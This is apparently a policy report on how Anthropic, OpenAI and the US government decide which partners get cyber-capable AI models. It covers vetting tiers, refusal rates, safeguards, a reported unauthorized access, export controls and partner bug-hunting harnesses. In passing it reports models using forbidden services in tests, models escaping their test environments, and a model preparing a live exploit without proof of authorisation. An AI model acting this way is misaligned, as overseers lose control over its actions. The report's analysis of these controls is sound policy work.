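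OpenAI proposes to replace the list of invited firms with clear criteria for checking applicants' identities and looking for signs of trustworthiness, and to automate the process over time. In April it planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams this way. Under clear criteria, unlike an invitation system, applicants can find out what they need to show, and a small firm can qualify even if nobody at the developer has heard of it.

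In practice the difference is smaller, because OpenAI also gave its most permissive models to selected users first. It started with vetted security vendors in April, although that first group explicitly included researchers too. A company that writes the criteria for a "legitimate defender" also still decides who gets access, though less directly.

Part of the dispute is over whether safeguards work. In April OpenAI believed that existing safeguards reduced the risk enough for a broad release of its current models, and expected similar ones to be enough for the more powerful models it was about to release. It thought only models trained to be more permissive needed tighter control. Anthropic wrote in May that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of a Mythos-class model. A developer that trusts its safeguards can sell a strong model to everyone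 and reserve the permissive version for verified users, while one that doesn't has little choice but to restrict access to the strong model.

### Small maintainers and open release

The strongest complaint against starting with vendors concerns small open-source projects, whose code is used in the largest companies' products. In 2021 a flaw in Log4j, a free component for recording what a program does, left a huge number of businesses exposed at once. When only large firms have the best model, the volunteers behind such components get the bug reports but can't use the model themselves. The Center for Internet Security blames backlogs of reports for the closure of reporting programmes at cURL, the data-transfer tool, and at the Internet Bug Bounty, which pays people for finding flaws in open-source software.

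A model that finds flaws can also help these maintainers check reports and draft repairs, and by June many Glasswing partners were using Mythos Preview to write patches. This partly answers the objection that maintainers already have more bugs than they have time to fix, and that another tool for finding bugs would make the problem worse. Volunteers probably need help with checking and patching more than a company with a large security team does.

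A better reason is that small software projects are hard to vet. Large projects have known leaders and established procedures, but many small ones are run by one or two people whom the AI developer has never met. In 2024 an engineer found a back door in XZ Utils, a compression tool used in many versions of Linux. The person who planted it had spent about two years earning the trust of the tool's maintainer, and would have passed a check on whether they really maintained the project.

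AI companies can help open-source maintainers without giving them unrestricted access to a model. OpenAI says it has reached more than 1,000 open-source projects with free security scanning, and Anthropic's scans serve a similar purpose. An AI company could also let maintainers use a strong model inside a closed environment that holds only their own code. This would take more supervision than a normal account but would limit what an impostor could do.

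Advocates of open release go further and want anyone to be able to download strong models. Security researchers have long valued openness because it lets more people check the code and the tools. Open models also let a hospital or a ministry examine its software without sending it to a foreign company. UK AISI also lists as a benefit that a provider can't change or withdraw a model its users already hold. Glasswing's members lost access to Mythos 5 when Anthropic switched it off in June.

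Releasing everything on the first day creates a timing problem because it sets L to zero in the small model. Defenders then have to find a flaw, fix it and get the fix installed, while attackers only have to find it and exploit it. More defenders would find more flaws, but they couldn't speed up installation. The argument for openness is much stronger once attackers have an equivalent model, since restriction then holds back only people who obey the rules.

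Events this autumn raised some doubts about the case for open models. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, reconsidered his position after a surge of critical vulnerability disclosures that people had begun to call "Black October". He described it as the moment when the cyber risks of AI started to materialise. But he also thought that more people and resources were going into patching, and took reports of overstretched response teams as a sign that the system was working. A surge in disclosures can't settle the matter, because a successful effort by defenders would also produce one at first.

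### The precedent of Spectre and Meltdown

Large companies have had secret head starts before. On 1 June 2017, Google's security researchers told the chip makers Intel, AMD and Arm about the flaws that became known as Spectre and Meltdown. Processors save time by predicting which instructions they will need next and running them early. The researchers had shown that this left traces a program could use to read data it wasn't allowed to access. Chip makers, operating-system developers and cloud companies had to work together to fix the flaws, so a small group worked on the repairs in secret for seven months.

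Google normally allows 90 days before publication. In a letter to a US House of Representatives committee in early 2018, AMD wrote that Google had extended the deadline twice, eventually to 9 January. The secret came out on 3 January, after outsiders noticed unusual changes to Linux's public code and worked out that there was a serious reason for them.

The main cloud services had protections in place or nearly ready by then, which counts in favour of the method. Those outside the group did much worse. FreeBSD's developers heard only in late December. Theo de Raadt, the founder of OpenBSD, complained that only the largest companies had received advance notice. Intel told the committee that it had not informed the US government's cyber-security officials before the flaws became public because it had no sign that anyone was exploiting them.

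Secrecy also gave less protection than it might seem. Other researchers, including a team at Graz University of Technology in Austria, found Meltdown independently during the same year. If several academic groups could find it, a hostile state might have found it too. In such a case, defenders can only guess at their lead over attackers, which may already have run out.

Glasswing differs in that Anthropic gave partners a tool for finding unknown flaws, rather than starting with one known flaw and a clear list of the companies that had to fix it. That makes it harder to say who needs to be included, since any project might have the next serious flaw. Mythos Preview found the 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, which had been left out in 2017.

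### Microsoft's advance notices

Microsoft has given approved security vendors a similar head start since 2008. Through its Active Protections Program, it sends them technical details of flaws shortly before it publishes the fixes. The vendors use this information to update their own products, so that customers have some protection by the time attackers can begin studying the fixes. They promise to keep the details secret.

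At least one company has broken that promise. In 2012 Microsoft expelled a Chinese firm, Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, for breaching its confidentiality agreement after attack code for a Windows flaw appeared online.

A more serious suspicion arose in July 2025, when Bloomberg reported that Microsoft was investigating whether the programme had leaked details of flaws in SharePoint, the company's software for sharing documents within an organisation. Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative, which buys and reports vulnerabilities, said that members of the programme had received notices on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July. Microsoft dated the first attempted attacks to 7 July, one day before it released its fixes. It attributed attacks to Chinese groups, two of them linked to the state.

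The timing suggests a leak but doesn't prove one. A researcher had demonstrated the attack at a hacking contest in May, and someone else could have found the same flaws. Even so, in August Microsoft stopped giving sample attack code to members in countries, including China, where companies must report vulnerabilities to the government. Those members would instead get a written description at the same time as the fix.

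A developer faces the same trade-off when it adds early partners. More vendors can protect more customers, but each one is another place from which a secret could leak. A leaked notice from Microsoft exposes a few flaws that the company is about to fix, whereas a stolen Glasswing login could let an attacker search for new ones. Microsoft can't recall a leaked notice, but Anthropic can cancel the login once it notices the theft.

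## How partners are vetted and on what terms they use a model

Anthropic chose the first members of Project Glasswing, and in June it was still working on a formal way to apply. By then organisations had spent two months lobbying the company for access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Since 6 October, security teams have been able to apply for one of three tiers through an online portal.

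The new system grew out of a smaller Cyber Verification Program, which Anthropic promised when it launched Glasswing. The program was for security professionals whose work Anthropic's new safeguards would block. The first version was free, had one level of access, and covered only the Opus and Sonnet models, which were already on general sale. In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which made Mythos 5 broadly available but blocked dual-use cyber work (work that could help either a defender or an attacker). The October version of the program added the Mythos models themselves, and Glasswing's members moved into its highest tier, Specialized Access.

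OpenAI took applications from the start and changed its access tiers as its models changed. In August it replaced the split between GPT-5.5 and the more permissive GPT-5.5-Cyber with two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders general-purpose models with looser safeguards, and Daybreak Red adds models trained specifically for security work.

### Applying

A small penetration-testing firm breaks into clients' systems with their permission and reports the weaknesses. To use Claude for this, it has to apply for the middle tier, Red Team Access. The applicant has to show Anthropic a physical identity document and may also have to take a live selfie. The firm also gives its legal name, address and business registration number, and describes its work. An independent researcher goes through the same identity check but can apply only for the lowest tier.

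The firm must also show that it does this kind of work. One piece of evidence in the firm's own name is enough, such as a recent credit for finding a flaw with a CVE number or a recognised testing accreditation. A firm without such evidence can still qualify if it has been registered for a year, advertises its testing services, employs at least two certified testers and can supply a recent report or client reference. In-house teams must meet different requirements, including proof that their company has a security programme, such as an ISO 27001 certificate or a bug bounty that has run for a year.

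Anthropic aims to decide on Red Team applications within two weeks, though it warns that high demand is causing delays. Its target for Defense Access, the lowest tier, is two days. Specialized Access has no target because Anthropic reviews each application with the US government. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

OpenAI had argued for clear criteria in place of hand-picked partners, but it now tells applicants less than Anthropic does about what they need to prove and which documents will get them in. It considers identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". That last criterion could favour large vendors, but OpenAI doesn't explain how much weight it carries. Daybreak Red is open only to organisations, with a few exceptions, and buying a contract doesn't guarantee entry to either tier.

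### What the model stops refusing

A request can fail at two points. A separate system screens requests and blocks any that look dangerous. If a request gets through, the model may still refuse it because of its training. Daybreak Blue removes the screening from GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model may still refuse requests. Daybreak Red offers GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less.

OpenAI measured the difference with a set of advanced requests, such as chaining several exploits together or getting past a login. The ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them, and the same model under Daybreak Blue completed 2.0%, so Blue makes almost no difference to the most sensitive work. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%, compared with 57.3% for GPT-5.5-Cyber, whose refusals had frustrated researchers. OpenAI gave no comparable figure for the everyday defensive work that Blue is supposed to help with.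 The test measures willingness, so a model that scores well may still write exploits that don't work.

An earlier example from OpenAI shows what each level of access allowed in May. A user asked for a working exploit for a published flaw, to check a fix. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refused and offered safer help, such as a tool to check for affected versions. With Trusted Access, the same model wrote the exploit and a vulnerable practice server to try it on, but it would not attack a live address. GPT-5.5-Cyber also prepared the live attack and tested it on a practice system.

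| Tier | Who can apply | Work it opens up |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, checking whether flaws are real |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised penetration tests, writing exploits and attack tools |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, research into the most severe techniques |
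| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Reviewing code, analysing malware, checking flaws and fixes |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | Authorised penetration tests, writing exploits, advanced vulnerability research |

Anthropic prohibits some requests in every tier, including those for mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks (which overwhelm a system so that nobody can use it), physical damage, extortion, election interference and anything with a stated malicious purpose. OpenAI forbids work that is malicious, unauthorised or beyond what the target's owner has agreed to. In May it said that its safeguards for Trusted Access users still blocked credential theft. In August it showed GPT-5.6-Cyber accepting a request to write a tool that gets past a Mac's password store and decrypts the browser's cookies. Much depends on who the user is at this level, because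 an authorised tester and a thief could use the same program.

The most sensitive tier, Specialized Access, is an odd fit for Glasswing's members. Anthropic designed it for teams that attack critical systems with permission, and says that most infrastructure organisations working on defence don't need it. Glasswing's members mostly joined to find and fix flaws in their own software. The tier also allows at most 25 approved users per organisation, and Anthropic's published rules list no exception for former Glasswing members. If the cap applies to them, it will be tight for a company the size of Microsoft.

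Daybreak Blue has become less useful. Under the rules in force in late November, it reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and older general models, but Blue users get the standard safeguards on the newer GPT-6.2 models. An organisation needs Red to get fewer refusals on those newer models.

### GPT-6 Cyber and the Critical rating

Even Daybreak Red customers don't automatically get GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI's strongest security model. They need a further approval and a security setup that OpenAI has verified. By default, the model accepts requests through OpenAI's API only from networks that OpenAI has approved, according to Riley. OpenAI planned to extend the model to all Red customers within weeks of its launch on 5 November, but its rules still required the extra approval at the end of the month.

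OpenAI rates GPT-6 Cyber "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level in the Preparedness Framework it uses to grade dangerous abilities. Under the 2025 edition, a model could reach that level by developing working zero-day exploits for many well-defended real systems without human help. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6-Cyber one level lower, at High. GPT-6 Cyber still failed against the fully hardened targets in OpenAI's own challenge set, so OpenAI must have based the rating on other results or on caution.

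A model's rating for hacking ability doesn't alone determine who can use it. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that OpenAI had delayed GPT-6 Astra after it reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests. OpenAI then released Astra broadly in September with the same Critical rating, while GPT-5.6-Cyber stayed restricted despite its lower rating. This fits OpenAI's earlier position that models trained to refuse less need tighter control.

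### From approval to use

After either company approves an organisation, an administrator there normally has to choose which staff or projects get the extra abilities before anyone can use them. OpenAI's extra abilities are off by default, and users of its coding app, Codex, also have to turn them on themselves.

Higher access tiers have stricter account security requirements. Anthropic requires organisations with Defense Access to use a second login check and replace their access keys every seven days. From 15 December, they will need a login method that resists phishing, and Anthropic will no longer accept long-lived keys. For Red Team Access, an organisation must also attest that it runs background checks, uses only devices it controls and restricts outgoing network traffic. OpenAI requires individuals in Daybreak Blue to have a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key.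 It gave existing users until 1 October to add a key or lose access.

Anthropic's default approval covers only work on an organisation's own systems and independent bug hunting. A penetration-testing firm needs to apply separately to test a client's network, which counts as external use. Under the usual arrangement, the firm's staff operate the model and review the results before giving the finished version to the client. Anthropic also accepts applications for defensive products in which customers can't direct the model or see its raw output. It doesn't yet approve products that let customers prompt the model directly.

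OpenAI makes a similar distinction. Ordinary Daybreak users may test systems they own, operate or have explicit permission to test, but they can't offer access to customers. Firms that want to serve customers go through a partner programme, in which access to the model stays with the approved firm. OpenAI says safeguards can include a defined testing scope, logging and human oversight, "depending on the work", so arrangements could differ considerably between partners.

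Anthropic normally keeps data from everyone in its programme to look for misuse, and by default its staff must be able to review activity that its automated systems flag. Some organisations have exemptions that let them use the models for internal work without Anthropic keeping their data. Approval for OpenAI's Daybreak doesn't include such an exemption, which is a separate arrangement.

Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time, at its sole discretion, if it sees activity that violates its policies. It warns that it may remove a firm that uses the programme to serve customers without approval. The published rules don't describe an appeal.

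### Prices and credits

Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in credits for free use under Glasswing. The full sum would pay for at least 5,000 searches the size of the OpenBSD search, which cost under $20,000.

OpenAI committed $10 million in credits when it launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February. It now offers defenders $1 billion in Daybreak credits, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak*. Credits cost the developer less than their face value because it only has to supply the computing power, so these totals are not comparable with cash grants such as the $4 million that Anthropic gave to open-source organisations.

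The prices below are for short requests and exclude discounts for repeated input. The last column shows the cost of a hypothetical job that sends 10 million tokens to the model and gets 1 million back.

| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Example job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | $25.00 | $125.00 | $375 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, including under Daybreak Blue | $4.00 | $20.00 | $60 |
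| GPT-5.6-Cyber | $12.50 | $75.00 | $200 |
| GPT-6 Cyber | $20.00 | $100.00 | $300 |

The Mythos Preview prices are Anthropic's rates for use after the credits run out. The GPT-5.6 figures come from OpenAI's price list, and those for GPT-6 Cyber come from a software directory, TrustList's *GPT-6-Cyber*. Daybreak Blue carries no surcharge, but moving the example job from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-5.6-Cyber more than triples its cost. Models also differ in how many tokens they need for the same work, and OpenAI says GPT-5.6-Cyber tends to use more than Sol, so the real gap is probably wider. These sums are small for a large vendor compared with the salaries of the engineers who check the findings, but a volunteer maintainer would notice them as soon as the credits ran out.

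### What partners have to share

Under the published terms, partners need to tell the public very little. Glasswing's partners were to share information with one another only as far as they were able, so each company decides what its lawyers and customers will allow. The only commitment with a deadline was Anthropic's promise to report within 90 days.

The later programmes don't fill the gap. Anthropic's rules for verified users and OpenAI's rules for Daybreak cover who may use a model and for what, but they don't require partners to publish results. They also don't require partners to record how many hours they spent, how much code they searched without finding anything or how many of the model's reports were wrong. A private contract might require some of this, but outsiders can't assume that it does.

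Where the developers keep data, they can see what partners asked for and what the model answered, including many failed attempts that no partner will announce. With the partners' consent, they could publish aggregate figures, such as the share of searches that led to a confirmed vulnerability, without revealing anyone's flaws. The published terms don't commit either developer to doing so.

### Where the gate can fail

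On 21 April, two weeks after Glasswing's launch, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview since the day Anthropic announced it. Bloomberg relied on documents and an unnamed source. The source also provided screenshots and a live demonstration, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The group was reportedly not using the model for cybersecurity. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, wrote that the group still had access.

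Anthropic said it was investigating "a report claiming unauthorized access" through the environment of one of its outside vendors, and that it had no indication of wider activity. It neither confirmed nor denied the access. Other outlets largely repeated Bloomberg's reporting, so the public evidence comes mainly from one news organisation. Still, a live demonstration is fairly strong evidence that somebody got in. The claim that the group did nothing harmful has less support because it comes from an anonymous source.

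If the report is right, the weak point was one of Anthropic's suppliers, so vetting the partners more carefully would not have helped. A developer that restricts a model has to secure everyone's access to it, including that of contractors who never applied to use it for security work.

Vetting can establish that a firm exists, does security work and has skilled staff, but even when it works as intended, it doesn't show that the firm controls what those staff do with the model. A credit for a CVE, for example, proves that a firm once found and reported a flaw, but not whether a bored or disgruntled employee could use the model to attack a competitor.

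The developers enforce some of their rules directly. Anthropic counts approved users in its developer console, and an organisation that exceeds its limit loses the extra access in all its workspaces. A stolen GPT-6 Cyber key should not work from an unapproved network. But Anthropic relies on the applicant's word for background checks and outgoing network controls, and in May OpenAI let organisations attest that their logins resisted phishing. An outside audit, such as the one behind an ISO 27001 certificate, is better evidence, but the auditor may have visited before the firm had the model and may not have looked at how employees use it.

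Permission to attack a target is even harder to check. In OpenAI's example from May, the user named a live address and asked the model to run an exploit against it. The request contained no proof that the user owned the system, but GPT-5.5-Cyber went ahead with the preparations. A developer could require a signed authorisation for each target, but that would slow down legitimate testers, and a letter isn't difficult to forge. Anthropic has red teams confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and relies on them to do so.

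An honest employee can also lose control of the model. In OpenAI's test with forbidden services, GPT-5.6-Cyber sometimes used services that were off limits. GPT-6 Cyber rarely did, and never in the runs where OpenAI added safety instructions. OpenAI recommends that customers isolate the model from sensitive systems and the open internet. It also strongly encourages them to use a mode in which an automatic reviewer checks risky actions before the model takes them. In August it did not require that mode, so a vetted firm could still give the model full access to its computers.

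## The US government's part in choosing partners

Anthropic picked Glasswing's first members itself in April 2026. By late autumn, Anthropic and the US government were jointly reviewing every application for the company's highest access tier. The government's influence comes from a published presidential order, private requests, an unpublished framework and, in one case, export controls.

Officials objected to a developer's choice of partners even before the order was signed. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give Mythos Preview to another 70 organisations. The White House cited national security and questioned whether Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both its existing users and the government. The second concern suggests that officials saw private partners partly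 as competitors for limited computing power. The objection didn't delay Anthropic for long. It announced about 150 new members on 2 June, the day President Trump signed the order.

### The order of 2 June

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), mostly assigns tasks to federal agencies. It gave them 60 days to create a classified test for AI models and a voluntary framework for developers.

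The US government uses a test to measure how capable a model is at cyber work. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic intelligence service, consults other officials and decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". Because the test is classified, outsiders can't check where the threshold lies or whether the NSA applies it consistently. Agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate".

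Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days. The two can also together choose "trusted partners" for early access, to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure.

Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) describes the 30 days as a period before public release, but the order itself places them before release to "other trusted partners". The government therefore gets access before companies such as Cisco or CrowdStrike.

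Giving the government access first could leave partners less time to fix flaws. In the earlier example, partners had a 120-day lead and needed 44 days to fix a flaw and get the fix installed. If a full review took 30 days off that lead, they would finish in time for about half of the flaws they found, down from 63%. An earlier draft of the order gave the government 90 days, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. By the same calculation, that would have left partners 30 days, too few to get any fix installed. Trump put off signing that version after objections from the industry, including David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser on AI.

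The order could help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. Neither developer's first published list named an organisation of this kind. The Department of Homeland Security has to make security tools easier for them to get, and these can include covered models where appropriate. However, the agency responsible for this work, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), has lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials under this administration, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute.

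CAISI, which was already testing models for the government, has no named role in the order. Officials also told it to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the order, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

Trump's order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. But it leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact. It also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a firm that officials keep off a partner list can't rely on the order to challenge the decision.

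### Twenty partners for GPT-5.6

In June, before the agencies had finished the framework, the White House's cyber and science policy offices asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small set of government-approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. An unnamed source told Axios that officials stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" abilities and they wanted to be sure its safeguards were adequate. On 24 June OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wanted every relevant part of the government to have tested and approved it.

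OpenAI began the preview on 26 June. In a statement quoted in *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6* (Combs, 2026), it confirmed that the government had asked for the limit and described the participants as partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". That wording leaves open whether officials could reject a name. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI sent names to the government, which responded to them, and that the first users were customers the government had approved. Altman told employees more bluntly in a memo that the government was approving access customer by customer, according to Quartz (2026). Quartz also cites a Bloomberg report that there would be 20 partners, some of whom could use the model through Amazon's Bedrock platform.

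Altman's memo to his staff is probably the best evidence of who had the final say, since he had little reason to exaggerate the government's power to them. The public knows the memo only through press reports. In it, he also wrote that the arrangement was "not our preferred long term model" and that he hoped for a wider release a couple of weeks later.

*ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) reported on 8 July that OpenAI would release GPT 5.6 the next day, after technical testing by the government and talks with company executives. According to Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), a White House official disputed that the administration had given a "green light", saying OpenAI didn't need one.

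The preview lasted 13 days, too short to give defenders a useful head start if fixing a flaw and installing the fix takes 44 days. It makes more sense as a pause for the government to finish its checks. OpenAI's own safety rating would not have required such a pause, because the company had rated Sol, the strongest GPT-5.6 model, below its Critical level for cyber abilities. In tests against Firefox and Chrome, Sol had found the beginnings of an exploit but hadn't produced a working one.

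### Export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5

On 12 June, two weeks before the GPT-5.6 preview, the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and its more restricted public version, Fable 5. The ban led Anthropic to withdraw both models for everyone, including Americans.

A ban on use by foreign nationals can force a general shutdown because a developer rarely knows its users' nationalities. A bank in New York might have Indian or British engineers working on the same code as Americans. To comply without a general shutdown, Anthropic would have needed every business customer to separate the two groups almost immediately.

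The ban, for which the government had cited national security concerns, ended on 30 June, when Anthropic announced that the administration had lifted the controls. CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), republished by ChinaTechNews, mentions weeks of intense negotiations but not what either side conceded. Companies that had built Mythos 5 into their defensive work had to do without it during the 18-day ban, and any estimate of the ban's benefits should account for that loss.

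The case shows that the order's promise not to create licences covers only what the order itself authorises. Export controls rest on separate legal powers. OpenAI therefore already knew of a recent example of compulsion when it received its voluntary request. But fear may not explain its cooperation, because Axios' source said the company had been working with officials on the release since before Anthropic withdrew its models.

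### A framework that few people have read

A White House official said the agencies had finished the framework by its deadline at the start of August, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the White House told companies about the contents in private meetings on 4 August and had no plans to publish them. It still hadn't published them on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

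Most of what outsiders know comes from people briefed on those meetings, whose accounts appear in Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition. During the 30-day review, the model is kept in a high-security environment where only a limited number of employees can use it, and detailed logs record who does. Officials from across the administration take part, so no single office is in charge.

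The government encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the version they planned to release. This makes the test more relevant to what customers will use, but leaves companies less time to fix any problems the reviewers find.

It is much less clear how the government and a developer then choose partners. Axios could not establish which organisations would qualify. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* suggests that membership of the trusted partner programme may be "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America", but describes widespread confusion about it outside the administration.

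The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the companies that can see the details of the government's rules. Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were also launch partners in Glasswing, so some companies that benefit from early access can see rules that firms competing for a place can't. A small security firm can look up what Anthropic's Red Team tier requires, but not what the government's list requires. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition from the left and right called for publication in September.

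The framework doesn't restrict open models after their release. Developers in China also have little reason to volunteer. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, who said the framework was "never going to be the right tool" for Chinese open models such as Kimi K3. It also quotes a source who said the framework depended on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces".

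### The dispute over informal licensing

By mid-July, two people familiar with the matter had told CNBC that the administration had begun to dictate which organisations could use the newest models. One said future releases would need explicit government approval for each partner. A White House official denied this, saying "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies".

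CNBC's sources connected the change to Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that the administration had launched that week. Under the June order, the clearinghouse coordinates searches for software flaws, confirms the findings and gets patches distributed, but it has no power over partner lists. If it was going to approve companies for access, as one source claimed, its role had grown well beyond what Trump signed.

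Later events don't fully support either account. CNBC said the moves left the future of Glasswing and Daybreak in doubt, but OpenAI launched new Daybreak tiers in August and Anthropic widened its own programme in October. The developers still run the application process and publish the entry rules. But Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access jointly with the government, which gives the government at least some say in who gets the fewest restrictions.

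Officials have a reasonable case for being involved. They may know of threats they can't disclose to a developer, and they are accountable for hospitals and power grids that might never become important customers of an AI company. A developer choosing alone also has a commercial interest in pleasing its largest clients. The Register's *Trump's AI E-(I)-O could let feds pick winners and losers* quotes a policy analyst at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank usually wary of regulation, who called the order imperfect but "a step in the right direction".

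The same article reports the worry that the government could favour companies on its side. OpenAI had made a similar complaint about developers in April. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), says the order is voluntary in form but creates substantial machinery. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, goes further, arguing that a secret threshold and a 30-day window together work as a gate that companies can't challenge.

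Whether this amounts to licensing depends on what happens to a company that refuses, and there is no clear public example so far. OpenAI agreed to the request it received, and the government used export powers outside the order to ban Anthropic's models. But a company can feel pressure even without a formal penalty, because the same government can stop foreigners from using its product. Published criteria and a right to a reasoned reply would leave less room for favouritism without revealing the classified test.

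Sacks objected to delay, writing after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July that "the rest of the world won't play by our rules" if America slowed itself down. This is a stronger argument against long reviews than against short ones. Thirteen days made little difference to OpenAI's position, but the 90 days in the earlier draft could have used up much of its lead.

### Allies and foreign companies

Allied governments need to protect their own networks, but Axios could not establish whether any of them would qualify as trusted partners under the framework. The June ban made no exception for allies, and it came during ENISA's long wait for access. Foreign companies also risk losing a model they depend on at short notice because of a decision in Washington, which gives them a reason to keep an open-weight model in reserve, even a weaker one.

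### Outside auditors under the White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the administration's new term for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The two-page agreement concerns how they control their own models and doesn't create a new way to choose partners. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers:

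- Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and conduct during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them.

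The companies also pledged to ensure that their models don't "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways" (quoted in The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). The pledge followed several incidents in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta escaped their test environments. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) summed up the Accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the Accord morally binding, but it created no legal duties.

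The Accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies agreed to hire an external auditor and form an internal safety team by the end of the month. They must also announce a timetable for technical controls by then. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January, and each company will aim to have its board committee meet by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors' work has no deadline. The auditors could also start a month before there are any standards for them to check.

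A good auditor could see things that no partner sees. Palo Alto Networks knows what a model did with the company's code, but a developer that keeps its customers' data can compare activity across many partners, including failed attempts, blocked requests and cases where the model acted outside its permitted limits. An auditor with access to those records and to the tests run during training could judge whether the developer's monitoring would catch a dangerous model or a dishonest customer.

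But the auditor would miss much of what partners learn. The developer's logs might record thousands of requests, but not how many hours a partner's engineers spent on false reports or whether customers installed the fixes. The auditor would have to ask the partner for that information, but the Accord binds only its six signatories. Apart from Anthropic itself, Google and Nvidia are the only Glasswing launch partners among them.

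Anthropic's records may also lack some partners' work, because the company exempts certain organisations from data retention when they use its models. An auditor could still examine how Anthropic grants those exemptions. Under the Accord, the auditor's report would go to the board committee, and the published commitments don't require Anthropic to release it.

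## What partners did with the models and what they reported

Several Glasswing partners have published accounts of how their engineers used Claude Mythos Preview. The accounts follow much the same sequence: choose some code, let the model search it, reproduce what it finds, rate the flaw, fix it and ship the fix. The engineers also agree that a model does poorly if it is just given a large body of code and asked to find bugs. They built a harness, which is software around the model that divides the search into small tasks, lets the model run code and collects the results.

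### How a search works

Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing: what Mythos showed us* (2026) explains why the harness matters. An ordinary coding agent follows one idea at a time, and its working memory fills up. A single session on a 100,000-line repository might usefully cover 0.1% of the code before the agent starts to lose earlier findings. Cloudflare therefore ran about fifty agents at once, each looking for one kind of attack in one part of the code.

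Cloudflare used the model on more than fifty of its own repositories, in eight stages. An agent first maps the code and notes where data from outside comes in. Hunting agents then search for flaws, and write and run small programs to trigger the ones they suspect. Another agent, which can't report flaws of its own, tries to disprove each finding. The next two stages search thinly covered areas again and merge duplicate findings. In the tracing stage, which Cloudflare considers the most important, an agent checks whether an attacker could reach the flaw from outside the system. The results prompt new searches, and a last agent writes up each finding in a standard form.

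Mozilla built its harness on its existing fuzzing system. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, its engineers began with Claude Opus 4.6, watching it work and adjusting their instructions. They then ran many copies on temporary virtual machines. They gave each copy one file to search and told it, in essence, that this part of the code contained a bug and that it should find the bug and build a test case.

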